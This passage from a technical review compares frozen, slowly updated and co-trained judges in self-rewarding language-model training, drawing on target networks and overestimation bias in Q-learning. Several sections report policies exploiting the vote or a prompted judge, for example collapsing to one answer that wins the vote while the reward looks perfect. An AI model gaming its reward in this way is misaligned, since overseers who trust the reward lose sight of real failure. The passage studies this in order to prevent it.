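| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 19.73 | 17.92 | 17.62 | 25.90 |

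The researchers also trained both models on the MATH training set and tested them on AIME 2024, which makes 16 comparisons in mathematics. The slow teacher beat the frozen one in 15 and tied in the other. The frozen teacher did better than the current policy in nine comparisons and worse in seven, so neither was clearly better.

The largest gap for Qwen is on GSM8K, but it is the hardest to interpret. Training on the answer key produced the worst of the four models there, even though its labels were the most accurate. The base model scored only 27.82% before training, and much of the rise probably came from learning to present an answer in the expected form. MATH500 and AMC are better guides for this model. Training on the answer key gives clearly the best results on both, and the slow teacher scores two to five points above the other label-free methods.

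Measurements of label accuracy support the case more strongly. During training, the slow teacher's pseudo-labels became steadily more accurate, while the frozen teacher's accuracy stayed nearly flat, at around 25% for Qwen3-4B-Base. When the current policy voted on the labels, their accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. Supporters of a slow judge would predict this pattern, and it doesn't depend on how well a benchmark reflects training quality.

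### When to stop the run

The main results for current-policy voting leave out its worst failure. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they are identical to the scores that *Co-rewarding* elsewhere labels "before training collapse", which were 73.4% on MATH500 and 64.1% on GSM8K. After the collapse, the model scored 2.8% and 4.9%. For this model at least, the main comparison between the slow teacher and a co-trained judge uses the co-trained judge's results from before the collapse.

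Deciding when to stop training requires correct answers to check the model against. The researchers monitored their runs on the 5,000 labelled questions of the MATH test set, which includes all of MATH500. A developer without labels would have had to rely on the reward, which quickly reached its maximum under current-policy voting and gave no sign of trouble. The slow teacher did not need early stopping in these runs, which may matter more in practice than its lead of a few points.

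The collapse did surprisingly little damage outside mathematics. On CRUX, a benchmark of reasoning about code, the model's score fell from 53.00% to 52.75%. The model could apparently still reason, but it had learned to finish mathematics problems with an answer that won the vote, as in the example of 142 and 0.

Freezing the teacher in Co-rewarding-II also freezes the reference policy, because the method uses one model for both to save memory. The comparison with the slow-teacher runs therefore can't rule out that the fixed reference policy contributed to the frozen-teacher runs' lower scores. Its effect was probably small, since the KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the flat accuracy of the frozen labels is a likelier cause.

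Another method from the same paper, Co-rewarding-I, is meant to break the loop without any delay. A separate model rewords each question, the current policy answers both versions, and the answer that wins the vote on one version becomes the label for the other. This was stable on the MATH training set but collapsed on DAPO-14k, where the slow teacher did not. The researchers suspect that the DAPO-14k questions leave less room for varied rewording. A simpler reason may also be that a policy that answers 0 to everything wins the vote on both versions. Rewording doesn't prevent this, but an old copy of the model can help because it lacks habits the policy has only just acquired.

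### A smaller lead in a later comparison

The slow teacher had a much smaller advantage when Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran it and current-policy voting as baselines for their own method in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*. Every method sampled 32 answers per question, using 16 to update the policy and the other 16 to help construct the labels. Training made one pass over DAPO-14k, a little over 200 steps, at a third of the learning rate used in *Co-rewarding*. The researchers tested each model on a validation set every 20 steps and kept the best checkpoint.

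Their own method addresses a different weakness of voting. Whether an answer wins depends partly on which other answers are in the sample, so a correct answer can earn a reward in one group but not in another. The method calculates what each answer would have earned in many possible groups drawn from the same pool and averages the resulting training signals. The researchers applied it to both kinds of judge. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding.

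| | Current policy votes | Slow teacher | Current policy votes, averaged over groups | Slow teacher, averaged over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 18.4 | 18.4 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.0 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.5 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 |

Without the averaging, the slow teacher led by at most 0.7 points. Its lead was 1.1 to 1.5 points when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with other reinforcement-learning algorithms or on other datasets. Scores on a benchmark varied by about 0.7 points over five repeated runs, so the smallest leads are weak evidence on their own, though the slow teacher was never behind. Its standard deviation was 0.76, compared with 0.69 for current-policy voting, so it did not make the results more repeatable.

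Averaging over groups helped more than slowing the judge did. A current policy with averaging beat a slow teacher without it on all four models. Over a short run, noise in each vote seems to have done more harm than rapid changes in the voters.

The small gaps don't necessarily contradict *Co-rewarding*. Keeping the best checkpoint hides any later collapse, and a lower learning rate with a single pass over the data gives the policy less opportunity to learn to exploit the reward. If a slow teacher mainly helps by letting training continue safely, comparing the best checkpoints from short runs will miss most of that benefit. But the result counts against any claim that a slow teacher gives much better labels from the start.

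### A loop small enough to measure exactly

In these experiments, researchers could check the judge only on questions with known answers. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a toy system with no language model. The policy and the judge are separate small neural networks. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are $8^4=4{,}096$ possible outputs. Each output has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge, though the judge's initial scores are partly accurate. With so few outputs, Sarr could calculate exactly both the policy's expected quality and the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality over all possible outputs.

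| Judge | Mean true quality | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Updated once every ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Corrected continuously with the true qualities | 2.214 | 0.993 |

With the co-trained judge, the policy improved in the first iteration and then hardly at all. By the third iteration it was writing nearly the same output every time. The judge's scores for those outputs kept rising, so training looked successful by that measure. Freezing the judge kept it accurate, but the policy's final quality was almost the same as with the co-trained judge. Updating the judge every ten steps produced a better policy than either method. The judge with access to the true qualities produced a better one still, which shows that the policy could have improved further.

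The slow judge ranked the 4,096 outputs slightly less accurately than the frozen judge did, yet it produced a better policy, so overall accuracy can't explain its advantage. The updates may have made the judge more accurate on the few outputs that the policy was writing. Or the changing score may have moved the policy off a mediocre output before it settled there. Sarr also tested resetting the judge to its starting weights every few iterations. This raised quality to 1.770, and in some runs the policy began to explore again, which gives some support to the second explanation.

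The size of the advantage is uncertain. One of the five baseline runs got stuck at a much lower quality than the others, which lowered the average. When Sarr replaced the single judge with the average of several, the bad run no longer occurred and mean quality rose to 1.747, although the best runs did not improve. Avoiding bad runs could therefore account for nearly half of the slow judge's lead over the co-trained one.

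Sarr also tried intervals of two and five policy updates and reported the best result, which came from the longest interval, ten. The ideal interval might be longer still, but it can't be unlimited, because a judge that isn't updated until the end of the run is frozen. Q-learning has a similar trade-off, but its targets include rewards from the environment, and Sarr's slow-judge condition has no equivalent.

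Sarr's best result without continuous access to the truth was 1.977, which he got by combining updates every ten steps with occasional corrections from a small set of outputs with true labels. He found that the corrections helped mainly when the judge was already changing slowly. If that carries over to language models, slow updates would be most useful to a developer who can get a few outside labels, because a correction has more time to take effect before the policy changes further.

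### Delaying the labels

Another way to slow a judge's changes is to combine its new verdicts with its past ones. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this to train a judge that picks the better of two answers. The judge is itself the model being trained, and no separate policy writes the answers. For each pair, the method averages eight new verdicts, each −1 or +1, and adds the average of the labels the pair received on earlier passes. The sign of the total becomes the new label. If the new verdicts average −0.25 and the past labels average 0.5, the total is 0.25, so the new label is +1, which keeps the earlier preference. If the total is zero, the pair gives no reward.

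This is very cautious. If every past label for a pair was +1, even eight verdicts of −1 only bring the total to zero. The label can't reverse until a later pass, once that zero is in the record. Training lasted four passes, so a label that started wrong would often have stayed wrong to the end.

The memory still helped a little. Over five tests of judging, voting among current verdicts alone raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 68.6 to 69.5, and adding the memory raised it to 70.3. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 70.9, 71.7 and 72.2. Reinforcement learning on human labels gave 69.8 for the smaller model and 72.5 for the larger, so the model's own labels did about as well with the memory added. The full version of ConsistRM scored higher, at 71.0 and 73.5, but it also rewards written explanations that resemble one another, which is unrelated to delay.

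### Updating the reference policy slowly

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, compared moving, fixed and absent teachers in another setting. They trained Ouro, a language model that runs the same layers up to four times before predicting the next word or part of a word, and that can learn to stop early. The reward for stopping after pass $k$ is:

$$R(k)=\ell(k)-b-\lambda\,(k-t)$$

Here $\ell(k)$ is the log-probability that the model gives the true next token after $k$ passes. The teacher is a moving average with a weight of 0.995, so it averages over about 200 steps. It stops after $t$ passes and gives the true token a log-probability of $b$. The last term penalizes the model for using more passes than the teacher. The training text supplies the true token, so the model never judges its own answers.

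Without a teacher, the model learned to stop too early and its accuracy dropped sharply. A fixed teacher prevented this, and a moving teacher gave even better results. Tang and colleagues explain that a fixed teacher limits the model to what the first checkpoint could do, while a moving one raises the standard as the model improves.

Their equations don't quite support this explanation. The method makes eight attempts at each token and subtracts their average reward. $b$ and $t$ are the same for every attempt, so they cancel, and raising the standard doesn't change which attempts training favours. The teacher can still affect training in other ways, because it selects the uncertain tokens to train on, determines the size of $\lambda$, and acts as the reference policy in a weak KL penalty. The run without a teacher also lacked this penalty. The experiment does suggest that a moving anchor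 can be better than a fixed one, but it provides little evidence about a moving judge.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' TR-DPO separates the two roles completely. It makes soft or hard updates to the reference policy but keeps the preference labels fixed.

These updates let old labels keep influencing training. With a fixed reference policy, a pair loses influence as its margin grows. A hard update makes the reference identical to the current policy, which resets the margin to zero and the pair's weight to one half, so the same label changes the policy again.

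With soft updates, the margin levels off. Suppose training adds 0.1 to the margin at each step and the reference policy moves 1% of the way toward the policy each time. If log-probabilities blended the way weights do, the margin would settle near 10, and at β = 0.1 the pair would keep a weight of about 0.27 while this continued. This is useful when the labels are right and a fixed reference policy would hold the policy back. When a label is wrong, the policy keeps learning the error. Slow updates to the reference policy can only change how far the policy follows the label, whereas slow updates to a judge can change the label itself.

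### Taking rejected answers from the past

An old copy of the model can also supply answers to train against. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in the loop designed by Yuan and colleagues. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. In a run with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four rounds.

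Small gaps make the judge's choices less reliable, and they also weaken training when the choices are right. The direction of a DPO update is:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The first term makes the preferred answer more likely, and the second makes the rejected one less likely. If the model represents the two answers almost identically, the terms nearly cancel and the policy hardly changes.

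To keep the preferred and rejected answers distinct, the method samples seven answers from the current model and seven from the initial one. The current model judges all 14. Its own highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model is rejected. A trial round of DPO on these pairs then produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above the preferred answer, the new answer replaces it. The real round of training starts again from the current model, using the improved pairs.

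The judge is as up to date as in the original loop, so any benefit comes from the choice of answers. Using only the old rejected answers, without the future model, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after four rounds from 19.9% to 25.7%. The full method reached 27.9% in two rounds, which took about the same computation because each round trains two models. On Arena-Hard, the corresponding scores were 8.8, 13.4 and 14.6. The conference version of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, published in 2026, reports that the approach also helps online reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

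Old rejected answers also have a drawback, because the pairs reward length along with quality if the initial model writes short answers and the current one writes long ones. This seems to have happened with the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B. The method raised its raw win rate from 3.4% to 8.2%, but its length-corrected rate hardly changed, from 3.37% to 3.41%. The larger models kept substantial gains after the correction, so length can't explain the whole effect.

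Wang, Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with fixed outside judges from the AutoJ family. The 6-billion-parameter judge gave results similar to self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter judge gave better ones. The temporal method beat the ordinary loop with both judges. Preferred and rejected answers can therefore become too similar even when the judge never changes, and freezing the judge or updating it more slowly would not fix that.

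## Whether a delayed judge converges on anything correct

A delayed judge changes more slowly, whether it is getting better or worse. In Q-learning, the delay doesn't determine where the estimates end up, because each refresh of the target network multiplies the old error by γ or less and observed rewards replace the agent's first guesses. Weissmann and colleagues prove that if the fitting errors added at each refresh have a finite sum, the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values no matter how wrong they were at first.

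If the agent replaced every observed reward with zero, its estimates would still converge, but to zero, which would show nothing about which actions are good.

In a closed self-rewarding loop, the judge is the only source of reward. A delayed judge can converge on good answers only if something corrects the first judge's mistakes, and delay alone adds no new evidence.

### A judge that scores by log-probability

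The easiest judge to analyse scores an answer by its log-probability under a snapshot of the model, so the answers the snapshot was most likely to write score highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this a "stylized" reward and use it because the mathematics is simple. The toy model below uses such a judge and is an illustration, not a published result.

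Suppose each round solves the KL-regularised objective exactly and takes the current policy $\pi_t$ as its reference policy. If the judge is a snapshot $\pi_\phi$, the next policy is:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\pi_\phi(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

In the first round, the judge and the reference policy are both the initial model $\pi_0$, so the resulting policy is proportional to $\pi_0$ raised to the power $1+1/\beta$. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* derives the same formula for one round. Every later policy is also proportional to a power of $\pi_0$. A power above 1 shifts probability toward the answers that were already most likely, which researchers call *sharpening*.

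Now refresh the judge every $K$ rounds. If the power is $e$ when the judge refreshes, each of the next $K$ rounds adds $e/\beta$ to it, so the whole block multiplies it by $1+K/\beta$. After $T$ rounds, where $T$ is a multiple of $K$, the power is:

$$\left(1+\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{T/K}$$

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the initial model gives odds of 1.25 to 1 in favor of the wrong one. The table shows the result of six rounds at β = 1.

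| Judge refreshed | Power of the initial probabilities | Odds of wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 64 | 1.6 million |
| Every 2 rounds | 27 | 414 |
| Every 3 rounds | 16 | 36 |
| Not during the six rounds | 7 | 4.8 |

Under every schedule, the wrong answer becomes more likely with each round. Delay only slows this down. A frozen judge takes 63 rounds to reach the power that a co-trained judge reaches in six, and a moving-average judge falls in between. If log-probabilities blended as weights do, the power would eventually grow by a factor of $1+\sqrt{\alpha}$ per round at β = 1, which is 2 for a co-trained judge (α = 1) and 1.1 at α = 0.01.

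DPO would change these speeds because it ignores the size of the score gap, but it wouldn't change the direction, since this judge labels the wrong answer as preferred in every pair that contains both the right and the wrong answer.

### Holding the reference policy fixed

If the reference policy stays at $\pi_0$ and only the judge refreshes each round, the power $e_t$ follows a different rule:

$$e_{t+1}=1+\frac{e_t}{\beta}$$

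This has the form of a Bellman update with γ = 1/β for a single state that gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself. When β is above 1, the power converges to $\beta/(\beta-1)$. At β = 2, for example, it goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, toward 2. At β = 1 it grows by one each round, and below 1 it grows exponentially.

This loop has a contraction like the one in Q-learning, and a large enough β makes it stable. But the initial model's preferences replace the observed reward. At β = 2, the wrong answer's odds settle at $1.25^2$, or about 1.56, so its lead has grown.

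The contraction also erases good information. Suppose the first judge is a better model that prefers the right answer by odds of about 7.4 to 1. At β = 2, the wrong answer's odds fall to 0.46 in the first round. If the policy then becomes its own judge, those odds rise to 0.85 and 1.15 over the next two rounds and eventually settle at 1.56 again. If the good judge were kept frozen, they would stay at 0.46.

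The penalty helps only if it is large relative to the rewards. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 to training on majority votes, and it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the penalty and the reward pulled the policy in opposite directions and made training oscillate. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak. With a reward of 1 for matching the vote, the exact solution multiplies the winning answer's odds by exp(1/0.005), or exp(200).

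### When sharpening finds the right answer

The two-answer example starts with the wrong answer ahead. If the right answer had started ahead, the same formulas would have made it win without any outside information. So the value of sharpening depends on how often a model's most likely answers are correct.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give an exact condition. Let $P$ be the probability of a correct answer when the initial model's probabilities are raised to the power $e$. Then:

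$$\frac{dP}{de}=P\,(1-P)\,g$$

where $g$ is the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. The initial model supplies the log-probabilities, and the sharpened model determines how often each answer counts in the averages. More sharpening helps while $g$ is positive and hurts once it turns negative. As the power grows without limit, only the single likeliest correct answer and the single likeliest wrong answer matter.

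The first rounds can therefore help even when the final result is wrong. Suppose the initial model writes a right answer 30% of the time, a common wrong answer 35% of the time, and 35 other wrong answers 1% of the time each. A little sharpening removes the rare mistakes, but further sharpening makes the common mistake dominate. The table gives the share of right answers. The first two columns are for a reference policy refreshed each round at β = 1, and the last is for one kept fixed at β = 2.

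| Rounds | Co-trained judge | Frozen judge | Co-trained judge, fixed reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| 2 | 35% | 39% | 42% |
| 3 | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| 6 | Under 0.01% | 25% | 42% |

A frozen judge gives a developer more time to stop training before the gains disappear. The fixed reference policy preserves the gains here, but only because β = 2 happens to stop the sharpening near its best point.

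The power that gives the best accuracy varies from question to question. Xiao and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 20 competition problems at powers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Of the problems they plotted, one reached its best accuracy only at 16, another was already perfect at 2, and three did best in between. Of the fixed powers, 2 came closest on average to the best choice for each problem. A co-trained judge in the toy model passes all of these powers within five rounds.

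Other work on sampling from sharpened models supports a more favourable view. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that sampling from a sharpened base model, with no further training, matches and sometimes beats reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such samplers mostly search for high-probability answers and don't reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of compute. When they trained models to match the distribution more faithfully, using the frozen base model's log-probability as the reward, the trained models were more accurate than ordinary low-temperature sampling only where the base model already suited the task. So a model's most likely answers are often good, but matching its distribution more closely helps only if that distribution already favours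 correct answers.

He et al. tested sharpening with a reward close to the toy model's. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems and scored its answers by their average log-probability per token under the current model. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. It changed a wrong answer to a right one on two problems and did the reverse on one.

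Even the two corrections fit the sharpening account. He and colleagues measured success by greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step and can miss the likeliest whole answer. Suppose 60% of answers begin with one word and split evenly between two endings, while the other 40% begin with another word and are all identical. Greedy decoding picks the first word and produces an answer with a 30% probability, missing the one with a 40% probability. On both corrected problems, the model's highest-scoring sample was usually right during training, so training mostly brought out an answer that the model already rated highly.

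They also prove that training on majority votes makes the model converge on the initial majority answer, whether or not it is correct, as long as each update makes some progress and the majority never changes. On four problems with 1,024 samples per step, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to about 99% in 50 steps.

In a further test, they took votes from the initial model once, on 1,024 problems, and used them as fixed labels for 1,024 updates. The policy came to match the labels perfectly, but its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. Fixed labels therefore don't guarantee a good result. But each update used a very small batch of old answers, and in their other tests such small batches caused a collapse within 20 steps even when the votes kept changing. The method of updating may therefore have caused much of the drop in accuracy.

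Unlike real training, the toy model treats every question separately. In real training, convergence on a wrong answer to one question doesn't always make the policy worse overall. When He and colleagues trained on six problems whose highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, the model began to solve two other problems that it had failed before. Training on 32 problems whose majority votes were nearly all wrong still improved its scores on two competition sets. He and colleagues think such small training sets change the model too little to damage its general ability. With 512 problems or more, however, the model learned to exploit the vote.

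### Adding a reward for correctness

An outside signal can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose a program or an answer key adds a bonus λ to the right answer's score, and let $L_t$ be the logarithm of the wrong answer's odds after $t$ rounds. It starts at log 1.25, about 0.22. With a co-trained judge and a refreshed reference policy:

$$L_{t+1}=L_t+\frac{L_t-\lambda}{\beta}$$

If the bonus λ is larger than $L_0 = 0.22$, $L_t$ falls in every round and the right answer eventually wins. At β = 1, a bonus of 0.3 puts the right answer ahead after two rounds, while with a bonus of 0.2 the wrong answer keeps gaining. With a frozen judge, the last term uses $L_0$ instead of $L_t$. The bonus must still exceed 0.22, but a bonus of 0.3 now takes three rounds to put the right answer ahead.

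Delay doesn't change how strong the outside signal has to be if the signal is present from the start, but it matters a lot if the signal arrives late. Suppose the bonus begins after six rounds at β = 1. By then the co-trained judge scores the wrong answer about 14.3 higher than the right one, so any smaller bonus fails. The frozen judge's score gap is still 0.22, so a bonus of 1 would put the right answer ahead after three more rounds, even though the policy has moved some way towards the wrong one. This advantage of delay fits Sarr's finding that occasional true labels helped mainly when the judge changed slowly.

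A fixed reference policy with β above 1 comes closest to Q-learning, because it combines a contraction with an outside reward:

$$L_{t+1}=L_0+\frac{L_t-\lambda}{\beta}$$

At β = 2 and λ = 1, the right answer's share settles at about 63%, whichever judge comes first. But the initial model's preference never disappears from this formula, so the right answer leads only if the bonus is above $\beta L_0$, which is 0.45 here. In Q-learning, the target does not permanently include the agent's initial guesses.

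### The theorems in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* studies nearly the same loop as the toy model with a co-trained judge and a refreshed reference policy, but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Each round samples $n$ prompts with two answers each and fits the next policy to the differences between the two answers' scores. The fit uses both the size and the sign of each difference, while ordinary DPO uses only the sign.

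The paper measures a model by its *policy condition number*:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own likeliest answer to prompt $x$. A model that gives its top answer a probability of 50% on half of prompts and 1% on the rest has a condition number of (2 + 100)/2 = 51. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that is certain of every answer.

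Long answers make κ very large. If no token in a 100-token answer has a probability above 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, so κ is at least about 38,000 for such prompts.

The first theorem concerns a single round. It shows that a hard case exists in which any self-rewarding method leaves the model at or below 50% on its own top answer for a substantial share of prompts. Up to constants and logarithms, that share is at least:

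$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the method can choose between. The proof uses a dataset in which most prompts are uninformative and the few useful ones have nearly uniform answers, with a slight preference for one. Learning that preference takes many samples, so one round isn't enough if $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$.

The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. With high probability, it bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

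$$\text{share}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{m\,\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\,q^{\,T-1}}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Here $c$ is the smallest probability that any model in the run gives to its top answer, and $m$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top two answers. The theorem assumes that both stay above zero on every prompt in every round, and that the set of available models includes the exact solution to each round's objective.

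It also requires β to be at most about $1/\sqrt n$. The main text and the proof use β in opposite ways, but in the proof it is the KL coefficient, so this condition requires a weak penalty. With 10,000 samples, β could be at most about 0.01. At that value, one exact round would raise the initial probabilities to the power 101, and the wrong answer's odds in the two-answer example would go from 1.25 to about six billion.

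The paper emphasises the last term in the brackets, which depends on the initial model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof derives this term by showing that each round's condition number is at most a constant plus a multiple of the square root of the previous one. This recurrence is a contraction, so a large initial value soon has little effect. The paper concludes that iteration lets a model overcome poor initialisation.

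Under these definitions, more rounds can at best halve the bound. Because $c$ covers every round, including the initial model, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the fading term is never larger than the permanent one. If we take $n$ = 1,000,000, $c$ = 0.01 and $m$ = δ = 0.5, and ignore the hidden factors, the bound is at most 8% after one round and 4% after any number of rounds.

The same definition gives $\kappa_t\le 1/c$ in every round without any contraction argument. If $c$ were defined without the initial model, the fading term could be large. But the theorem would still assume a minimum confidence for all the later models, which is much of what it is meant to explain.

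Correctness does not appear in either theorem. The single-round proof first shows that the new model gives high probability to the old model's top answer. The new model's own top answer must then be at least as likely. If the old model's top answer is wrong, as in the two-answer example, the theorem guarantees that the new model will be confident in a wrong answer.

The paper partly acknowledges this. It says that the early rounds only make the model consistent with itself and don't fit an outside preference, and it presents them as preparation for efficient learning later. This is a reasonable account of tasks where likelier answers are usually better, and the paper cites work in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning. The theorems also address a real difficulty, since a model with its probability spread over thousands of answers may rarely write its best one.

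But the result doesn't justify the paper's description of it as "a theoretical safeguard against model collapse", in which a flawed model amplifies its own biases. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every question with complete certainty has a condition number of 1, the best possible score. The theorems also can't show whether a delayed judge would do better, because they assume a judge that refreshes every round.

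### Judges that answer a prompt

A prompted judge, such as the one Yuan and colleagues used, compares an answer with written criteria. Its score isn't the answer's log-probability, so it can rank an answer that the policy rarely writes above a more likely one. In that case, the toy model's prediction that the more likely answer always gains probability no longer holds.

Suppose the wrong answer again starts with odds of 1.25, but a prompted judge scores the right answer 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, with a refreshed reference policy, each round multiplies the wrong answer's odds by exp(−1), or 0.37. The odds fall to 0.46 after one round and 0.17 after two. The judge's ability to recognise the right answer has the same effect as the bonus λ, without outside labels.

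Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen even though self-training can't create information that the model lacks. Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. For example, finding a language model's most likely answer is intractable in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model may therefore have knowledge that it can use to judge answers but can't easily use to write them, and training can make that knowledge available for writing.

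He and colleagues found an example in Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Simonds and colleagues also used. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles and had each model check its own solutions using a written prompt. Both models did much better with this reward than with a log-probability reward. The judge's accuracy dropped around step 200, when the policy began to exploit the judge, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

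They class this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a solution is correct. But a language model did the checking, and its reliability depended on the prompt. The smaller base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both, its accuracy rising from just over 60% to more than 80%.

An advantage in judging can also shrink during training. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models improvement as driven by the gap between a language model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions, with progress slowing as the gap narrows. The gap may never close completely, so the policy can stop improving while it is still worse at solving than at checking. Freezing the judge preserves whatever advantage it had at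 the start, along with its mistakes. Refreshing the judge can increase or destroy that advantage, depending on how training affects the judge's accuracy.

On some tasks, checking an answer is little easier than producing one. A model can check an arithmetic expression with a short calculation, but to check a date it has to know the date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study in which one model was no better at checking answers than at producing them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In the paper's own experiments with invented facts, models were better at checking the facts than at recalling them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. The paper also cites cases from other kinds of task in which models generated answers better than they checked them.

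## Whether freezing removes overestimation

A judge can be right on average and still overrate the answers that training picks. Suppose a model writes four equally good answers, and the judge's score for each is its true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The answer with the largest error gets the highest score, and that score is usually too high. The maximum in the Q-learning target causes the same overestimation bias. Freezing the judge doesn't prevent it, because the bias comes from choosing the highest score, and a frozen judge's scores still contain errors.

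### How large the bias is

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, blamed this effect for some of the failures they had seen when combining Q-learning with neural networks. If $n$ actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error anywhere between −ε and ε with equal probability, the highest estimate is too high on average by:

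$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions, that is two thirds of ε. The bias is largest when all actions are equally good, and it disappears when one is so much better that the errors can't change which one ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in board games, where few moves are good, and a lot in robot navigation, where many movements lead to places of similar value. Answers sampled from one language model are probably closer to the navigation case, especially late in training, when the best and worst answers become more alike.

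For independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, a direct calculation gives:

| Equally good answers compared | Average inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 8 | 1.42σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ |

On average, a judge's errors lower the lowest score by as much as they raise the highest. If those errors have a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale, the highest and lowest scores for four equally good answers will differ by about one point on average.

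Overestimation doesn't require the errors to be random or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered $m$ equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have an average square of $C$. They proved that the highest estimate is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whatever the source of the errors. The result also applies to a frozen judge that gives the same answer the same score every time.

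*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses a roulette experiment to show how large overestimation can get when an agent trains on its own estimates. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses about five cents on average, so walking away, worth $0, is the best choice. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at about $22.65. When the learning rate decayed more slowly, it still valued them at about $9.60. The values of the bets differed by only a few cents, so the inflation hardly affected the choice among them. But the value of walking away was not inflated, so the agent preferred to bet.

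### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best action and to say how good it is. Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, keeps two sets of estimates, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and trains them on separate experiences. The target for $Q_A$ is:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_B\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

$Q_A$ chooses the action and $Q_B$ supplies its value. If their errors are unrelated, an overestimate in $Q_A$ doesn't raise the value from $Q_B$. But the target can be too low, because $Q_A$ sometimes chooses the wrong action. If one action is worth 1.0 and the other 0.5, and $Q_A$ chooses the better one 80% of the time, the values from $Q_B$ average 0.9.

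Double DQN takes its second estimate from the target network that DQN already has, so it needs no extra network. The live network chooses the action, and the target network supplies the value. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found overestimation in DQN on all 49 Atari games they tested. On two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

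Ordinary DQN also uses a delayed copy of its network, but it still overestimates action values because the same copy both chooses the action and estimates its value. Delaying the copy and correcting this bias are separate remedies, and each made soft divergence less common in the Atari study of the deadly triad by van Hasselt and colleagues.

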